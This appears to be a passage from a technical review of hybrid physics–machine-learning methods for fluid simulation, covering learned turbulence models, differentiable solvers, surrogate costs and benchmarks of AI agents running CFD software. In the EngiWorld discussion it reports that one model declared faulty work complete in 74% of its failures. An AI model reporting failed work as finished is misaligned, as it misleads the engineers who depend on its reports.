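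A purely learned model did worse in a similar test. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) reports that when the oceans were made 4 degrees warmer, land warmed by 3.9 degrees in NeuralGCM, 3.8 in a conventional model and only 1.8 in LUCIE, which has no solver. The models differ in other ways too, so the solver may not explain the whole gap. In the same study, one NeuralGCM run became unstable after about 14 months. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM also has no input for greenhouse gases, so users have to supply future sea temperatures.

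### Learning a turbulence model from two ducts

*Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* compares hybrids with purely learned models on the same scarce data. Fluid in a straight square duct circulates weakly towards the corners, but standard turbulence models do not predict this circulation. The paper's hybrid, DARSM, uses a network to adjust seven coefficients in a more elaborate turbulence model. The researchers trained it through the solver on simulations that resolve every eddy, at Reynolds numbers of 5,000 and 17,800, and tested it at four others, from 4,410 to 40,000. The table gives the squared velocity error, multiplied by 1,000.

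| Method | What the network supplies | Average test error | Error at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANS without learning | Nothing | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepONet | The whole flow | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| PINN with data | The whole flow | 57 | 109 |
| RANS with a learned force | The missing force | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| DARSM | Seven coefficients | 3.6 | 3.8 |

DeepONet, a neural operator, did slightly worse on average than RANS, which used no training data. DARSM's squared error was less than half of DeepONet's, so its typical velocity error was about a third smaller. When the researchers trained the same kind of network without the solver and then inserted it into RANS, the solver failed to reach a solution.

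Two cases are very few for training a neural operator, and the paper does not show how many DeepONet would need to perform as well. For each test, the researchers also used the other three test cases to choose the network's size and decide when to stop training, so each result relied on five simulations.

DARSM, trained only on ducts, also worked on a very different flow, over a row of hills where the fluid breaks away from the surface. It cut the error there by a factor of 4.6 compared with ordinary RANS, about as much as a version trained on hills. The learned force, which was also trained through the solver, improved on ordinary RANS in the duct but not over the hills, so restricting the network to a few coefficients in a physical formula seems to have mattered as much as the training method.

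### Solvers that cannot be differentiated

Most industrial solvers do not provide the derivatives that this training needs. In *Mosaic*, Rehmann, Zimmermann and Häfner (2026) tested 14 solvers, 12 of which they chose because they provide derivatives. The other two, OpenFOAM and deal.II, are established engineering codes. Users of closed commercial software generally cannot add derivatives to it.

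Even a differentiable solver may need too much memory, because working backwards through a simulation normally requires the state at every step. Rehmann and colleagues could go back at most a few thousand steps with 80 gigabytes of memory, on a grid of only 48 cells a side. The typical LES run that Ashton and colleagues priced has 500 million cells and 200,000 steps, and storing just its velocities and pressures would take about 1.6 petabytes. Keeping a few hundred states and recomputing the others would reduce this to several terabytes but take more computing.

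RANS is easier in this respect because it solves for a steady flow, so only the final state matters. But standard software for calculating derivatives failed on DARSM's equations with a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The researchers had to derive their own method, which reuses the solver's internal routines. Calculating one set of derivatives this way took 11 minutes on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and the grid for a DrivAerML car has about 10,000 times as many cells.

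Some methods don't need the solver to supply derivatives. *End-to-End Mesh Optimization of a Hybrid Deep Learning Black-Box PDE Solver* (2024) estimates them by changing the solver's inputs slightly and running it again, which adds solver runs to every training step. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) suggests letting an ordinary surrogate predict several steps and then running the full solver for a few, to correct the forecast before its errors grow too large.

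### When the network hides a mistake

Suppose the experimenter with the spring wrongly believes that its stiffness is 3, when it is really 4, and lets the network depend on position as well as speed. The network will learn the friction plus an extra force of −x, because −3x − x = −4x. The model fits every measurement, so she can't detect the mistake from its error. But when she doubles the stiffness, the known part becomes −6x and the network still adds −x, so the model has a stiffness of 7 where the real spring has 8.

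If she asks the training algorithm to find the stiffness as well, every value fits equally well, because the network can compensate for any error in it. Such a parameter is called non-identifiable because even perfect data of this kind cannot determine it. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the network fits all the data and the known equation contributes nothing. According to *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026), this matters most when somebody plans to change the known part, as a designer does.

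The best remedy is to limit what the network can represent. A network that receives only the speed cannot reproduce the spring's force, so the measurements determine the stiffness. Another remedy is to fit the known part first and freeze it before training the network, as in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026). For the spring, this would give a stiffness close to 4 because friction is weak, but in general the fitted values may differ from the true ones.

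The problem does not always arise. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker (2025) found that replacing a known term in a chemical reaction model with a network sometimes made very little difference to how well the data determined the rest of the model. An engineer can check her own model by training it several times from different random weights. If the estimated stiffness varies between runs, the data has not determined it.

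### One flow's correction in another

A learned turbulence model usually receives only local information, such as how quickly the fluid is stretching and rotating at one point. Two flows can look the same locally and still need different corrections, according to *Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling* (2025). A network trained on one of them will apply the wrong correction to the other, and the result can be worse than ordinary RANS.

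A learned correction can worsen predictions that were already good. *Data-driven Augmentation of a Turbulence Model in Three dimensional Separated Flows* (2025) notes that earlier work derived corrections from three-dimensional flows without considering their effect on two-dimensional ones, where they can make the original model less accurate. *Towards a Generalized SA Model* (2025) reports that many learned models cannot predict the flow along a flat plate, one of the simplest cases in aerodynamics. A correction for the wake of a car could therefore make the predicted friction on its roof less accurate.

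DARSM's success on both ducts and hills is encouraging, but both are textbook flows with simple shapes. *oRANS* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, generating high-fidelity data inside the simulation of the target flow and fitting the turbulence model to that data. The correction then suits that flow, but every new flow needs some high-fidelity simulation.

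## AI agents that run solvers instead

The methods described so far all train a network on simulations, though some need only a few. A firm could instead have a general AI model run the solver. The model has already learned textbook physics from text, and the solver applies the governing equations to any shape. Predicting the drag of a new car would then take one simulation of that car and no training examples.

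AI agents that run solvers are the most serious challenge to the claim that data is the bottleneck. How strong that challenge is depends on whether the model can set up the solver correctly and whether a firm can afford a solver run for every question. In tests from 2026, the best models operated flow solvers almost perfectly when the instructions specified most of the choices, but they were much less reliable on longer engineering tasks.

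### From request to result

An agent is a language model that can issue commands, read the results and choose its next command. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, describe one that operates OpenFOAM, a free and widely used flow solver. For the air flow around a car, one of their test cases, it works roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into a specification that covers the speed, the properties of the air, the turbulence model and the quantities to report. It marks which entries are its own assumptions. If an unconfirmed assumption could change the answer, the run cannot start until somebody settles it.
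2. It loads the geometry. In these tests people supplied the surface files, so the agent did not have to design or repair the car.
3. It creates the mesh and lists the surfaces in it, because each one needs a boundary condition.
4. It writes the boundary conditions and numerical settings, then starts the solver.
5. It extracts the requested quantities from the output.
6. It checks whether the run finished, whether the solution is stable and whether the results meet the request. If a check fails, it corrects the earliest faulty step and repeats everything that depends on it.

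The checks matter because a solver can finish normally after doing the wrong thing. One run should have lasted 500 iterations but stopped after 145 without an error message, because the agent had copied a tutorial case that contained a rule for stopping early. The agent deleted the rule, reran the solver and got an acceptable result. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows (2026)* gives a harder example, an obstacle that the mesh does not represent properly. The solver cannot detect this because it computes the flow for whatever mesh it receives.

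The agent can also improve without changing the language model's weights. Yin and colleagues had a language model turn failed runs into written instructions, such as what to check first when a simulated nozzle produces impossible temperatures. On 57 tasks not used to write the instructions, acceptable results rose from 18 to 27.

### Finished runs and correct runs

Before adding those instructions, Yin and colleagues tried the agent on 126 tasks from FoamBench, most of them small variations on OpenFOAM tutorials. It completed 123 of the simulations, but only 52 met all the criteria for accuracy. On 100 harder tasks, it completed 72, and 6 were acceptable. For most of the other numerically sound simulations, the agent reported the right quantities, but at least one value was too far from that in a reference simulation.

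Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, found a similar gap for wind around buildings. Their basic agent delivered all the files on 28 of 30 tasks but earned marks for its numbers on only 6. Automatic checks during the work raised this to 17, though only 3 tasks got full marks. In one case the checks revealed that the agent had reported one velocity for each of 52 points, when the raw data had 20 successive values per point.

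Both groups used inexpensive versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Stronger models do far better on tightly specified tasks. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) gave 12 models one attempt at each of 28 tasks, 14 in OpenFOAM and 14 in Ansys Fluent, a commercial flow solver. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 28, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 25 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 22. The other nine models succeeded in 68 of their 252 attempts. Most Fluent answers had to be within 0.1% of the reference, but the tests required little engineering judgement, because every task came with a mesh or a solved case and the instructions fixed most of the settings.

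A task about the drag on a cylinder shows why textbook knowledge is not enough. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra both failed to specify which surface Fluent should measure, so Fluent reported zero drag. Kimi K3 treated the zero as a sign of a mistake, selected the surface and got 1,271.7 newtons. GPT-5.6 Terra also recognised that the zero was wrong, calling it "not a credible total cylinder drag", but it decided that its set-up was correct, and the rest of its analysis failed.

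Success also depends on knowledge of the software. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary coding tool with nothing built specially for simulation. The model passed 81% of 110 FoamBench cases without tutorials and 96% when it had to read a relevant tutorial first. It passed only 5 of 15 tasks in COMSOL, a program for problems that combine several kinds of physics. The FoamBench rates are not comparable with those of Yin and colleagues, who used another model and other criteria.

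Agents doing finite element work also do better when more is settled in advance. The agent in *PDE-Agents* (2026) only fills in the parameters of a solver that people have already checked, and it succeeded 98% of the time after correcting its own errors. Writing the code is harder. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% on specified finite element computations with up to three attempts at each, and 96.5% when a second agent tested the code.

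Whole projects are still well beyond AI agents. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. When a task required passing work from one program to another, only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale on import. In another, the agent applied a load as a pressure instead of a force.

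These problems were hard partly because they prescribed the software and steps. On four of them, all 28 attempts failed, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the models could choose their own. More worrying for engineers, Claude Opus 5 declared faulty work complete in 74% of its failures.

### Agents that direct surrogates

An agent can also use a surrogate in place of the solver. Ito, Katagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model—Orchestrated Workflow*, describe such a system at Honda. It helps designers shape the front of a car to reduce injury to a pedestrian's leg. In the standard test, a dummy leg strikes the front of the car. The surrogate predicts 13 injury measures for this test from ten parameters. Seven describe the positions of the bonnet, grille and bumper, and three describe how hard the parts push back.

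A designer types a request, and GPT-4o prompts the designer for how far each part may move. It then starts a search that tests 500 designs on the surrogate within seconds. In the demonstration, 35 of the designs met every injury limit, and another program turned those 35 into three-dimensional shapes.

The crash physics came from 1,800 simulations, not from GPT-4o. That many were enough only because Honda simplified the problem by modeling the front of the car as springs and masses. The dummy leg was still a detailed finite element model.

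The surrogate's average R² was 0.87, so it accounted for 87% of the variation in a typical injury measure. Its typical error was about 36% of that measure's normal spread (the square root of 0.13). The search makes these errors more harmful because it favours designs whose injuries the surrogate underestimates. Some of the 35 designs could well fail in a detailed simulation. Ito and colleagues say that selected designs need to be checked in one, but they report no such check and no physical test.

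P-1 AI, the company of former Airbus executive Paul Eremenko, is building an engineering agent called Archie that also directs other models. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Eremenko said the company generates its synthetic designs by building a catalogue of component models and rules for joining them, then assembling hypothetical products and simulating each one. Most are close to established designs, and a few are extreme.

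The company trains specialised models on this data, including a surrogate for performance. A language model divides an engineer's request among them and is also meant to operate existing design software. This approach replaces one data problem with another. Eremenko estimated that an aircraft with a million different parts would need a catalogue of 100 million to a billion parts. When he was interviewed in 2025, his staff were still building catalogues by hand.

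He gave little evidence. The company had published what he called a "toy demo" on home cooling systems, and it planned to measure Archie's error rate in a later pilot on data centre cooling. The interview therefore includes no measured accuracy or independent test.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose a solver run costs c, a surrogate needs N of them for training, the training itself costs T and each prediction costs s. After q questions, the surrogate is cheaper than the solver if

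N·c + T + q·s < q·c

Training and prediction usually take little compute compared with the simulations. The condition is then roughly q > N, so a surrogate saves compute once it has been used for more questions than there were simulations in its training data.

Honda's surrogate needed 1,800 solver runs and each search tries 500 designs, so the surrogate would start to save runs overall in the fourth search. This holds even if engineers check all 35 successful designs from each search with the solver, since four searches would then take 1,940 runs, compared with 2,000 without the surrogate. But an engineer would probably not run the solver on all 500 designs if a Gaussian process could help her choose the most informative ones. If 100 runs were enough for each search, the surrogate would not save runs overall until the 28th search, including the checks.

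A surrogate that needs fewer training simulations is worth building for fewer uses. Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026) note in *PhysicsBench* that industrial surrogates typically train on tens to a few hundred simulations. A single search could save that many solver runs. But choosing the network also takes work, because the best one changed with the amount of data in six of their seven tasks.

The speed required can determine the choice between a surrogate and an agent that runs a solver, regardless of cost. A designer who wants to see drag change as she adjusts a line on a screen needs a surrogate, and so does anyone whose solver takes days per run. For a single question about a new product, an agent with a solver is the obvious choice.

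Using an agent adds to the cost of a simulation. Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of $6.50 per task in *OSWorld-Science*, more than the $4.40 that Ashton and colleagues assume for a whole RANS run. But the agent only has to set up the first case, and a simple script can then run the variants. Agents would also make surrogates cheaper, because they could prepare hundreds of training runs and record their settings.

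### Whether the solver got a fair chance

The calculation above compares the surrogate with the slow solver runs that it learned from. A faster solver run might be just as accurate as the surrogate. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on machine learning for solving the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79%) had chosen a weak conventional method for the comparison. They recommend comparing the network with an efficient solver, at equal accuracy or equal running time.

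This can change the break-even point a great deal. Under Ashton and colleagues' cost estimate, a surrogate's total error can be twice its solver's, and an LES solver with twice the error needs a sixteenth of the computing. If each training run cost $52, answering a question with an equally accurate LES would cost $3.25. To break even, the surrogate would have to answer 16 questions for every training run, or 6,400 after 400 runs. This is a rough guide, since a coarse LES can go badly wrong where air breaks away from a surface.

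Some papers now make better comparisons with solvers. The paper that introduced DARSM for flow in ducts reported that a neural operator did slightly worse than ordinary RANS, and the paper on laminar flow around airfoils acknowledged that a solver is better for a single case. But *PhysicsBench* ranks 66 models against one another, which helps an engineer choose a surrogate but not decide whether a solver run that takes less compute would be enough. A few careful papers are also not enough to show that the overall share of weak comparisons has fallen.

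Kochkov and colleagues' hybrid was 80 times faster than the same type of solver on a finer grid. Its gain over the best conventional method was probably smaller, because solvers that represent the flow as a sum of waves are usually much more efficient for smooth turbulence in a simple box.

### What an agent cannot look up

An agent that runs a solver inherits the solver's errors. Yin and colleagues, Qu and colleagues and *OSWorld-Science* all used simulations as the reference in their flow tests, so a perfect score would only mean that the agent had matched another simulation. An agent could reduce the gap between solver and wind tunnel results by including the tunnel in its simulation, but it would need measurements to find out how much of the gap remained.

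A solver also needs material data as input. Handbooks list the strength of common steels, but they don't cover the fatigue of a new alloy or the strength of a particular glued joint. If nobody has measured these, the agent has to guess, and the simulation will still run if the guess is wrong.

Much design knowledge was never written down. An agent may find that a thinner rail saves weight, but not that the factory cannot press it reliably or that engineers rejected the same idea ten years earlier. Eremenko expects synthetic data to bring Archie only to the level of a new graduate. To go further, Archie would have to learn from customers' private records, which brings back the problem of locked archives.

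A better simulation can reduce the number of prototypes that fail, and so the number a firm has to build, but the firm still needs physical tests, such as crashing a real car, to check whether the simulation was right.
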